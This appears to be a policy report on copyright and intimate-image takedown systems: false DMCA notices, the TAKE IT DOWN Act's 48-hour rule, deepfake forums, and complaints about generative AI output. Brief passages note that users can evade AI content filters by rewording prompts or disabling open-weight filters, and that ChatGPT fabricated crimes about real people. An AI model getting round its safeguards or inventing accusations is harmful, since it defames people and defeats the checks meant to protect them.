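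The post's other objections are less convincing. One is that the researchers should have drawn their random sample again because one woman sent half the image requests in it. But a random sample of that size would rarely overstate one sender's share by much, so she probably sent about half of all the image requests in the archive. Another is that the finding that nearly 30% of notices were questionable seems inconsistent with Google accepting more than 97%. Both figures could be right if Google removed material without checking the notices.

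### Planted texts

Researchers can avoid arguments about which notices are valid by sending some they know to be false. In 2003 a team at Oxford posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, a nineteenth-century defence of free speech, on one British and one American host. The page said the text was freely available. EDRi's *Study* (2004), an article by a network of digital rights groups, describes how the team then used a free email account to complain in the name of a nonexistent John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation.

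The British host removed the page within a day. The American host answered after the third email and insisted on a statement under penalty of perjury. The researchers stopped there because they had invented the foundation they claimed to represent, and could not swear to their authority without risking a crime. European law required no such statement, so lying to the British host carried less risk.

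The demand did not help the American host recognise a false claim. Christian Ahlert, one of the researchers, wrote in a 2004 email, *more on copyright takedown experiment*, that the host was following a standard procedure and did not look at the content. Someone more willing to lie could have supplied the required words and might well have succeeded.

The test also can't show that the law caused the difference, because it included only one host in each country. *How 'Liberty' Disappeared from Cyberspace* (Ahlert, Marsden and Yung, 2004) attributes the difference to Europe's lack of a standard procedure, but the British company may have been less careful.

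The Dutch group Bits of Freedom tried the same approach with ten hosts in 2004. *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) describes how the group posted an 1871 text by Multatuli, who died in 1887, on a page that gave the date and said the work was in the public domain. Posing as a legal adviser with a Hotmail address, the group then claimed the copyright on behalf of a fictional society.

Seven hosts removed the text, one of them within three hours. Another gave the supposed lawyer its customer's address, telephone number and year of birth without being asked. Two hosts made him fill in a questionnaire about his claim. He gave a false address and the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall, and both hosts told their customer to remove the page within 48 hours.

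Of the three hosts that kept the text online, one never properly answered the complaint. Another, UPC, doubted the sender because of his Hotmail address. Only XS4ALL showed that it had read the page and knew the copyright had expired. XS4ALL had spent years fighting copyright claims by the Church of Scientology, which may explain why it was more careful.

The group's fictional customer never answered the hosts' messages, and some hosts may have taken the silence as an admission. Nas expected most real customers to reply or to take the page down themselves. The test also covered only ten hosts, so even if they were a random sample, the true removal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Still, the test shows that some hosts required little proof.

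### Notices against news reports

In 2026 several publishers reported that false copyright claims had hidden their journalism from Google's search results. Press Gazette reported that one such claim had removed a second of its stories about the company Clickout Media (Ponsford, 2026, *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*). Two weeks later it reported that spurious requests had led Google to remove thousands of articles (Waugh, 2026, *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*). Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a notice that briefly hid a report about a search-marketing firm.

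In October 2026, the Helsinki Times (2026) complained that false notices had kept some of its consumer guides and specialised reporting out of Google's results for months while its counter-notices waited in a queue.

These accounts come from the affected publishers and sympathetic outlets. They don't show what share of Google's removals were wrong, but they do show why speed matters. Southern (2026) warns in *Fake DMCA Complaints Keep Erasing Real Pages From Google* that a page can disappear before anyone resolves the dispute. A company that hides a critical article for only two weeks may avoid most of the harm to its reputation.

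A publisher also has less recourse when a search engine removes a link to its page than when its own host removes the page. As Urban and colleagues explain, the counter-notice rules protect a provider's subscribers, and a newspaper does not subscribe to Google Search. Google can offer an appeal, but the DMCA does not require it to restore a search result within 14 business days.

AI could make false notices harder to spot. Some providers told Urban and colleagues that they looked more closely at notices with misspellings or poorly developed arguments. Anyone can now ask an AI model to write a fluent legal complaint, so bad writing is no longer a reliable warning sign.

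### Sworn statements and penalties for false claims

The Mill test suggests that requiring a sworn statement deters people who are unwilling to lie under oath. It does much less to stop everyone else, and X accepted such statements from the fictional copyright owners in the 2024 experiment. Urban and colleagues recommend extending the penalty to the claim of infringement itself, which would also cover a real copyright owner who knowingly targets lawful criticism.

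Some victims of false notices have sued successfully under Section 512. In 2004 a court ruled against the voting-machine maker Diebold, which had used notices to suppress embarrassing material. But it is hard to prove that a sender knew a claim was false. In *Lenz v. Universal*, an appeals court held that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a notice, but it judged them by what they actually believed, even if that belief was unreasonable.

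*Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026) describes a more recent ruling by a federal court in Massachusetts against Channel 781 News, whose videos had been the subject of takedown notices. The court held that senders are protected if they believe the material is infringing, even if that belief is unreasonable. Gedlu works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represents Channel 781 and plans to appeal.

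Providers can sue too, but they told Urban and colleagues that such cases were slow, expensive and hard to win. Setting a minimum award for false claims, as copyright law does for infringement, would make lawsuits more worthwhile, but it might deter people with genuine complaints who can't afford a lawyer.

### Counter-notices

People rarely use counter-notices. Only one of the providers and copyright owners whom Urban and colleagues interviewed received more than a handful a year, and some services that handled thousands of notices received none. One copyright owner had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two corrected the owner's mistakes, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites that did not expect to be sued.

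Such a low rate could mean that nearly all the removals were correct. The critical blog post suggests that many users know they have infringed copyright, or find it easier to post the material again. Providers said instead that users were afraid of being sued by a large company and didn't want to give the complainant their address. One provider described allegedly abusive former husbands who sent copyright complaints about their ex-wives' pictures to find out where the women lived.

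One provider that closed accounts after three notices said that users often ignored the first two but were much more eager to send a counter-notice after the third. So at least some people leave removals unchallenged because the material isn't worth the trouble. A low rate of counter-notices is therefore poor evidence that removals are accurate. It also doesn't show how many were wrong.

Providers were reluctant to encourage counter-notices, and some feared being sued if they restored material. The Take It Down Act does not give people even this limited form of appeal when a platform removes their images.

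### Independent appeals

Fiala and Husovec tested whether an outside appeal would make providers more careful. In 2018 they recruited 80 students at Tilburg University, who took turns playing a provider and a creator whose content had received a complaint. The provider had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution, which represented deciding whether the content was illegal. Half the complaints were valid.

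The payments copied the incentives that real providers face. Each piece of illegal content a provider kept raised its chance of losing all its earnings from that set of five decisions by ten percentage points. Removing lawful content cost the creator four tokens but cost the provider nothing unless a complaint reached it. The creator could pay two tokens to complain, but the complaint had only a 25% chance of reaching the provider and cost the provider just one token if it did.

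Half the students also had access to an outside appeal, which a computer always decided correctly. A creator paid five tokens to appeal. If the creator won, the computer restored the content and the provider paid the creator eight tokens to cover the fee and some compensation. Including the value of the restored content, a successful appeal left the creator seven tokens better off, while a failed one cost five. A creator therefore gained on average by appealing if the chance of winning was above 5 in 12, or about 42%.

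| Providers' decisions in the last ten rounds | Without outside appeal | With outside appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful content removed | 70 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Illegal content kept | 21 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| All mistakes | 91 of 200 | 70 of 200 |

Wrongful removals fell from 35% to 19% of all decisions, and successful appeals then reduced them to 10%. Creators appealed in 31 of the 33 cases where they could, and won 15 of those appeals. They won 67% of the appeals about easy mazes, where they were more likely to know who was right.

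In the model, the appeal raises W, the cost of a wrong removal. But the students could not get more time to check, so part of the improvement may have come from their being more willing to keep content in general. Providers also kept more illegal content when creators could appeal, although Fiala and Husovec had too few observations to tell whether the increase was real.

The fall in wrongful removals is less certain than the table suggests. One statistical test gave a p-value below 0.003, but another gave 0.085, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The students also played in groups of four, so each version of the game had only about ten independent groups. The published version, *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022), still concludes that an outside appeal with suitable fees can reduce over-removal and make decisions more accurate.

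Real appeals would probably work less well than those in the experiment. Human reviewers make mistakes, and legal disputes are harder to settle than the mazes used in the experiment. The out-of-court bodies under the Digital Services Act can't force a platform to accept their decisions, whereas the provider in the experiment had to accept the computer's decision.

### Suspending people who send false notices

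The DMCA has a rule on repeat infringers but no equivalent rule for people who repeatedly send false notices. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit clearly unfounded notices and to temporarily stop processing notices from those who continue.

In the image-search sample, Google would have avoided about three-quarters of the questionable requests by ignoring the one woman who sent more than half of all requests. She was easy to identify because she kept using the same name. Without identity checks, though, a suspended sender could open another email account, as the fictional Dutch lawyer did after UPC refused to trust his first one.

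Suspension is also a poor remedy for errors by large automated senders. Members of Google's trusted-sender programme submitted more than 95% of the requests in the web-search sample, and most of those requests had no apparent problems. A provider that suspended such a company would also ignore many valid notices, and could lose its safe harbor for the pirated files identified in those notices.

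## The US 48-hour rule for intimate images

Until recently, a woman who asked an American platform to remove a nude picture of herself could usually rely only on the platform's own rules, unless she owned the copyright. Congress changed that with the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The Act made it a federal crime to publish such pictures without consent, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor. The criminal ban took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to set up a removal process. Since May 19, 2026, they have had 48 hours to act on a valid request.

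The Act created a legal duty to remove the same kind of intimate image that the same platforms previously handled under their own policies. Comparing removal times before and after the compliance deadline would therefore be a good test of whether a legal duty changes what platforms do, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison yet.

### Which platforms and pictures the Act covers

The Act applies to websites, apps and online services that are open to the public and mainly offer a forum for their users' content. It also covers any site that regularly publishes intimate imagery without consent as part of its business. Broadband providers, email services and sites that mostly publish material they chose themselves, such as a newspaper with a comment section, are exempt. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that small businesses, schools and end-to-end encrypted services have no exemption.

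A search engine may fall outside the definition because it mainly lists other sites' pages. That would be a significant gap, since in the 2024 study of copyright notices, Google removed private images from its results much faster than the hosts removed the pages.

The Act covers real pictures and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. A fake picture of someone in a bikini does not meet the definition of an intimate image, as Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out.

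It is somewhat unclear whether platforms must remove deepfakes. The criminal part of the Act treats intimate images and digital forgeries separately, while the part on removal mentions only intimate images. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that a court could conclude that Congress left forgeries out of the removal duty. But the Act also defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate image, which seems a stronger argument for including them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the removal duty, tells platforms that the duty covers deepfakes.

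### From request to removal

A request must be in writing and include:

1. the signature of the person shown, or of someone authorized to act for her;
2. enough information for the platform to find the picture;
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it appeared without her consent, with any relevant information that would help the platform to confirm this;
4. contact details.

She does not have to own the copyright, swear to anything or send an identity document. The Act doesn't require the platform to pass her details to whoever posted the picture. She therefore avoids the main drawbacks of both forms that X offered in 2024.

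The platform must remove the picture "as soon as possible", and within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. In that time, it must also make reasonable efforts to identify and remove "any known identical copies". In the 2024 experiment on X, reporting one copy had no effect on the others.

The duty to remove "known" duplicates could be narrow or broad. If "known" means copies the platform has already found, it may not have to search for more. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, says only that platforms must remove duplicates within 48 hours. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC takes the broad view that platforms must find the duplicates themselves, without victims having to report them.

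Platforms can find copies by hashing, which converts a file into a short fingerprint that software can compare with others. The FTC recommends hashing and suggests platforms share the fingerprints so other companies can block the same picture, but the Act requires neither. The Act also covers only identical copies. As Techdirt notes, someone with an AI image generator can quickly make many different fakes of the same woman, and she or her agent would have to report each one.

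### Comparison with the copyright procedure

*2025 Take It Down Act* (Rosenfeld and Myers, 2025) says the new process resembles the one for copyright but differs in several ways. The table adds more differences, taken from the two statutes.

| | Copyright (Section 512) | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect of a valid request | The host must act to keep its safe harbor | The platform must act |
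| Sworn statement | Authority to act for the owner | None |
| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours at most |
| Copies not listed in the request | No general duty to search | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| Telling the person who posted it | Required | Not required |
| Counter-notice | Yes | No |
| Penalty for knowingly false claims | Damages and legal fees | None in the Act |
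| Closing repeat offenders' accounts | Required | Not required |
| Protection for good-faith removal | Yes | Yes |
| Who can take the provider to court | The copyright owner | The FTC |
| Money at stake | Usually $750 to $30,000 per work | Up to $53,088 per violation |

The Act protects good-faith removal only when a platform relies on facts that make the unlawful publication "apparent", a condition that critics rarely mention. A platform that deleted every reported picture without looking at it might not qualify. But the condition probably gives platforms little reason to check reported pictures, because Section 230 and their own terms of service already protect them from most claims over removed posts.

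A larger difference is who can enforce the law. A record company can sue a host, but the Act does not let a victim sue a platform that ignores her. She can complain to the FTC, which decides whether to pursue the case. A separate 2022 federal law lets her sue the person who published the picture, although it may not cover deepfakes.

The maximum penalty is higher than the ordinary maximum for one copyrighted work, but its effect depends on how likely the FTC is to impose it. In the earlier model, a wrong removal cost the provider $5 and a correct one earned $1 of goodwill. If the FTC imposed the full penalty for 1 in 100 of the valid requests that a platform ignored, the platform would do better to remove the image whenever the request had more than about a 1% chance of being valid. That threshold would rise to 44% if the FTC imposed the penalty for 1 in 10,000, and to 83% for 1 in a million,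 which is about the same as under full immunity.

These figures are for a single request. The FTC would be more likely to sue over a pattern of ignored requests, and a platform that had ignored 1,000 valid ones could face penalties of up to $53 million.

A platform could also argue that Section 230 still protects it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not explain how its removal duty fits with that immunity. The FTC could reply that Congress implicitly made an exception, since the duty would otherwise have little force, and a court would have to decide.

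### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their new duties. On May 19 the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or offer no way to make one.

The FTC then warned 12 companies that run "nudify" tools, which turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes. In its letter, dated May 20, the FTC said the companies appeared to have no process for removal requests. It gave each company 48 hours to contact the agency and said the letter was not a formal finding of a violation.

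These warnings were about missing forms, which an official can discover just by visiting a website. To prove that a platform ignored a request, the FTC would need to know when the request arrived, whether it was valid and whether the picture was still online 48 hours later. Ferguson's letter to the large platforms asked them to give every request an identifying number, so that the victim, the platform and the FTC could all refer to the same request.

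By early December 2026, the FTC had apparently not announced a lawsuit or fine against any platform under the 48-hour rule, or published a count of the complaints it had received. It sued Digital Forensics in October, but that case concerns a service for victims of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). The FTC (2026) accused the company of misleading customers into believing it would identify the criminals and stop the attacks.

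The FTC said in May that it was already investigating violations, and six months is not long for a federal investigation. It has also kept publicizing the complaint site through a September consumer alert, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and an event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026).

The FTC may not have the resources to pursue many cases. Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that the agency would need special software, staff and expertise, according to CyberScoop's *FTC wants a new, segregated software system to police deepfake porn* (2025). The chair of the House subcommittee that heard his testimony agreed that a flat budget of $425.7 million would not cover the expected costs, Biometric Update reported.

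Prosecutors have acted against some specialized sites. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that the department seized websites in June 2026 that had published fake nudes of famous women. In September, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 more, which contained sexual images of 1,200 people, according to Cole's *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). A seizure can take down a whole site without a request from each victim, but prosecutors are unlikely to seize a large social network for missing a deadline.

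### New forms, but no removal test

The clearest change so far is in platforms' reporting forms. Indicator, a publication about online deception, checked 16 services three times between May 12 and May 19. By the deadline it had found some way to report deepfake nudes on every service except Apple's App Store.

Some of the forms were hard to find. Bluesky put the option under "Adult content" and seemed to require an account. Instagram had a small note at the bottom of a screen that led to a form outside the app. Indicator found no option for deepfakes inside the Snapchat app. In search results, advertisements for paid removal services sometimes appeared above the forms.

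X did not apply its rule on intimate images in the 2024 experiment. On its help page *US Take It Down Act*, it now promises to remove rule-breaking pictures within 48 hours of a valid request and to tell the sender the outcome. Users can report a post under the Act from the menu beside it, and people in the United States without an account can use a web form. The page does not mention copies or appeals.

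Having a form does not guarantee that a platform removes images, and nobody seems to have tested whether X or any other platform now meets the 48-hour deadline. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* reported that advocates for victims had little idea how platforms decide which posts to take down, and worried that too many would stay up. One of them, Omny Miranda Martone of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, thought a high-profile lawsuit might reveal some of how platforms make these decisions.

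Platforms could answer much of the question by publishing their own data. Techdirt called on them to publish the number of requests they receive, the share they reject, the average time to removal and the number of pictures they later restore. The Act doesn't require this, and a platform that averages more than 48 hours has a reason not to publish that figure, because it would show that the platform missed some deadlines.

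### Deepfake forums before and after the bill passed

The best quantitative evidence so far is about the supply of deepfakes, and it covers a period before platforms had to remove anything. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, examines two events in 2025. The House of Representatives passed the bill on April 28, and by May 5 MrDeepfakes, one of the largest deepfake sites, had shut down, saying that a "critical service provider" had cut it off.

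The researchers followed three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. One was 4chan's "Adult Requests" board, where people ask strangers to make or find sexual images. The researchers call the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. Website A has a section for deepfakes, and users of Website B label their posts with tags such as "AI-generated".

They used synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the two events. They combined the activity of other pornographic sections of the same forum, weighted to closely track the deepfake section before April 28. Any gap that opened afterwards was the estimated effect. They then repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the law had targeted it, to see how often a gap as striking would appear by chance.

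| Forum and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |
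| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |

For 4chan, 0.100 was the lowest p-value the test could produce, because it compared only ten sections. The researchers also read a random sample of 1,000 posts that opened threads on the 4chan board and found that 86.1% were requests for deepfakes. Many of these requests were for deepfakes of girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

The study gives good reason to doubt that the two events reduced deepfake activity on these forums. Its stronger claim, that they caused an increase, is less well supported. AI image tools were improving and spreading throughout 2025, which would have raised activity in AI sections faster than in other kinds of pornography even if Congress had done nothing. Website A's growth also began in mid-March, around the time of a British compliance deadline. 4chan was offline from April 14 to April 25, so its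 activity was recovering from an outage when the House voted.

Supply may have held up for several reasons. MrDeepfakes users could move to forums that were already larger. Website A's deepfake section alone had 104,418 posts, more than twice as many as MrDeepfakes. MrDeepfakes itself had opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community. Contributors also had little reason to stop, since the events did not reduce demand and the researchers found no sign that any of the forums were taking deepfakes down.

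The data end more than seven months before the 48-hour duty began, so the duty could still make a difference. But it starts only when someone sends a request, and Website A hides its deepfake section from people who have not registered. A woman whose colleague posts a fake of her there may never find out, and so never send a request.

### Critics and supporters

Critics expect platforms to remove too much. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and protection from liability for wrongful removals encourage platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never." She worries that people will use false removal requests against transgender people, sex workers and political speech. Rosenfeld and Myers expect rushed decisions to lead to unjustified removals, and suggest that platforms create their own procedure for restoring pictures.

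The law has no penalty for false requests, which is hard to defend. Copyright law's penalty is weak, but a similar penalty limited to people who knowingly lie would pose little risk to genuine victims.

The case for leaving out a copyright-style counter-notice is stronger. Under that system, the person who posted a nude picture could fill in a form, and the victim would then have to file a federal lawsuit within about two weeks to keep it offline. An appeal that kept the picture offline until an independent reviewer decided would protect lawful posts with less burden on her.

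Supporters also argue that the harm from leaving a picture online justifies removing it quickly. Techdirt is highly critical of the Act but accepts that it could relieve victims of the fear that an employer or a new partner will find the pictures by searching for their name. Cindy Southworth, Meta's head of women's safety, told Indicator that Meta supported the law and had already been complying with it for several months. Branum (2025), in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law*, wants platforms to make reporting easier while guarding against abusive requests, which she thinks could undermine trust in the whole system.

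Another objection is that the FTC may enforce the law selectively. Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill for himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". Pfefferkorn expects platforms close to the administration, particularly X, to face few consequences, while platforms with less political protection hurry to show they are complying. CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* also reports experts' doubts about the agency's priorities.

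If platforms share that expectation, the law could lead to errors in both directions. A company that thinks the FTC will never sue it has little more reason to respond to victims than it had under its own policy, while one that expects to be singled out for enforcement has reason to delete lawful pictures. There are no public figures yet on either type of error.

The removal duty could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Congressional Research Service notes that the highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent. Those rulings help defend the Act's criminal provisions, but the state laws did not include a removal process like the Act's.

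### Deadlines in Britain and India

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, has sent formal demands for information to 4chan and Website B, according to the Princeton study. In February 2026 the government announced plans to add a 48-hour deadline for intimate images, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

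That month, India cut its deadline for such complaints from 24 hours to two. A platform that misses the deadline risks losing its protection from liability for users' posts, so the Indian rule works more like US copyright law than like the Take It Down Act. In two hours, a platform can compare a picture with a list of known image fingerprints, but it rarely has time to ask the person who posted it for evidence of consent.

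## Complaints about what an AI model produces

Someone who complains about an AI model often can't point to a file to delete, as a woman can when she reports a picture to a platform under the 48-hour rule. If a chatbot generates a false statement that a woman embezzled money, the statement may exist only in one stranger's chat history. Deleting that chat would not stop the model from generating the claim again for the next person who asks. The developer also can't easily blame another author, because its own system generated the statement.

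A developer can respond to such a complaint in several ways:

- block certain prompts before they reach the model;
- check the model's output and withhold some of it;
- train the model to refuse certain requests;
- remove a feature, or close it to some users, such as children;
- retrain the model without the data that caused the problem.

Filters are usually the quickest of these, but users may get around them by rewording a request. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI combined several measures for DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. OpenAI removed explicit pictures from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, and checked the finished images. The researchers know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make nude pictures of particular people.

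Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion the same year with open weights, so anyone could download the model, run it and switch off its filter. A complaint to Stability AI might improve the next version, but it could not change the copies already on people's computers. Websites that distribute modified versions of such models can still delete them, so a complaint to one of those sites is more like an ordinary takedown request.

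### Does Section 230 cover generated output?

Section 230 does not protect anyone who is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information at issue. A chatbot company can argue that the user's prompt produced the answer and that the model is only a tool. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) discusses two appeals court decisions that limit this argument. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, the court protected a website's blank comments box but not its questionnaire, which made users answer discriminatory questions. In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, the court refused immunity to a company whose own processing had allegedly introduced errors into public records. A chatbot that garbles a court record seems closer to *Henderson*.

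A federal trial court in California addressed a closely related question in March 2026. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said that Facebook advertisements had lured them into a stock scam and that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's view that the wording, though inspired by the scammers, was "still the creation of Meta". The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he dismissed a similar case whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' own advertisements.

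The investors in *Bouck* still lost. In June the judge accepted Meta's argument that if it had helped write the false advertisements, this was a securities case, which federal law barred the investors from bringing under state law. As Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out, the March ruling took the investors' allegations as true and does not bind other courts.

What the AI does also affects whether a company gets immunity. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds that courts are increasingly reluctant to grant immunity early in cases about generative AI. But Crowell & Moring, another law firm, notes that in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) a court let X keep its immunity when it used AI to moderate posts.

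Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported in early 2026 that Section 230 had not yet come up in lawsuits against chatbot developers. The companies have instead argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words. But Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns that features which generate new material could lose both First Amendment protection and Section 230 immunity.

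Several proposals in Congress would reduce the uncertainty. A bill from Senators Hawley and Durbin would exclude generative AI from Section 230. One witness urged the Senate Commerce Committee to pass it before lower courts broaden the immunity as they did after *Zeran*. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which ten senators from both parties introduced in December 2025, would end the immunity for everyone. Roll Call (2026) describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would repeal Section 230 after two years and require chatbot developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent foreseeable harm. In October 2026 a House Democrat released another draft, which would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. None of these proposals seems to have become law.

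A platform that hosts a user's libel knows that its chance of being held liable (s in the model of a provider's choice) is close to zero. An AI developer can't be sure that its own chance is that low. Even a modest chance that a court will refuse immunity gives the developer some reason to answer complaints about false or harmful output.

### Song lyrics

Copyright complaints avoid this uncertainty because Section 230 has never covered intellectual property. On October 18, 2023, a group of music publishers sued Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, saying that it had trained Claude on their lyrics and that Claude reproduced those lyrics for users. Their complaint listed 500 songs.

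The two sides settled one part of the dispute in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which they signed on December 30, 2024, and the judge approved on January 2, 2025. Anthropic promised to keep its existing filters against copyrighted output and to apply similar ones to new models. It may change the filters if this does not make them materially less effective. The agreement also created a procedure for complaints:

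1. The publishers write to Anthropic that the filters are failing to block their lyrics.
2. Anthropic responds "expeditiously" and investigates, with the publishers' cooperation.
3. Anthropic explains in writing how and when it will fix the problem, or states clearly that it won't.
4. The publishers can ask the court to step in quickly.

Under this agreement, the publishers can notify Anthropic of a fault in a filter, rather than a specific file as in a DMCA notice. Anthropic must answer, but it has no deadline in days and does not have to fix the fault. Users who report a problem to an AI company usually can't demand an answer. Only these publishers can use the procedure, and only while their case continues. A songwriter outside the group who found her lyrics in Claude's answers would have to rely on Anthropic's own policy or sue.

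Anthropic already had filters before the agreement, so the gap of more than 14 months between the lawsuit and the agreement is a poor measure of how fast it acted. The publishers said that some of the filters were older than the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic*. The agreement followed a strong recommendation from the judge, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”* (2024) reports. There seem to be no public figures on how many notices the publishers have sent since the agreement.

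The filters later helped the publishers' case. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the judge dismissed their claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement in March 2025, because they had not shown that any outside user had infringed. She allowed amended claims to proceed in October, and Loeb & Loeb explains that she relied on the allegations about the filters, which suggested that Anthropic knew what some users were asking for. A developer that worries about such rulings has a reason not to build a filter until someone forces it to, as Wilkinson's reasoning in *Zeran* would predict.

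### What *Cox* means for AI companies

The Supreme Court's *Cox* decision has reduced that worry, because knowing that its users infringe no longer makes a company contributorily liable. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for what their users do. Copyright owners have already changed their approach. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reports that in April 2026 Concord amended a complaint to move its contributory claim from Anthropic to two of the company's founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, probably hoping to prove their personal intent.

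But Cox only carried files between its customers. When a chatbot writes out a song, the copyright owner can argue that the developer made the copy itself. That would be direct infringement, which *Cox* did not address. If courts accept the argument, AI developers will have a stronger legal reason to act on copyright complaints than broadband companies have. If courts decide that the user makes the copy by asking for it, developers will have little legal reason to act on a complaint.

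The DMCA's safe harbor for hosts probably doesn't protect AI developers from copyright liability for what their models produce. It covers material that users store, and a model's own output doesn't fit that description well. A developer therefore can't count on gaining protection by responding promptly to notices, as a host can.

### Characters and dead celebrities in Sora

OpenAI launched Sora 2, an app for making realistic AI videos, on September 30, 2025. At first, a studio that didn't want its characters to appear had to ask OpenAI to block them. Users quickly filled the app with characters from *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *South Park* and other shows. On October 3 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised copyright owners "more granular control", including the option to keep their characters out entirely. Cartoon Brew, which reprinted his post, describes the change as a move towards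 an opt-in system.

The law probably influenced this decision. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, told CNBC that OpenAI was "opening itself up to quite a lot of copyright lawsuits" (*AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble*, 2025). But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to please studios. In the same post, Altman proposed sharing revenue with owners who allowed their characters in the app. Disney was among the first to block its characters, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Sora MLK Videos*. It later made a deal to bring them to Sora. OpenAI closed the app in March 2026.

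Relatives of dead celebrities also complained. Living people had to give permission before others could use their likeness, but OpenAI had not stated a policy on the dead. The Public's Radio reported that Zelda Williams publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, the actor Robin Williams. Bernice King made a similar appeal about her father, Martin Luther King Jr. Users had made videos of him stealing from shops and making monkey noises. On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had blocked his likeness. CBS News' *OpenAI blocks Sora 2 users from using MLK Jr.'s likeness* adds that representatives of other dead public figures could now ask for the same.

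OpenAI answered copyright owners in three days, but only with a promise of future controls, and Altman warned that some unwanted videos would still get through. King's family waited 16 days, by which time OpenAI had actually blocked depictions of King. The difference in defaults is more telling than the difference in timing, because OpenAI moved towards asking copyright owners for permission first, while the families of the dead still had to find out about the videos and object.

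King is also an imperfect example of a complaint with no legal basis. US law does not let families sue for libel of the dead, and states disagree about whether a person's right to control the use of their likeness survives death. Georgia's highest court recognised such a right after death in 1982, in a case about plastic busts of King, so his estate had a stronger legal position than most families. The Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted such videos only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union, so public pressure probably mattered as well.

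### False statements about real people

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had described him as a criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim about Turley, an American law professor. OpenAI has not published a full list of the names or said when it added each one, so outsiders cannot measure how fast it responded.

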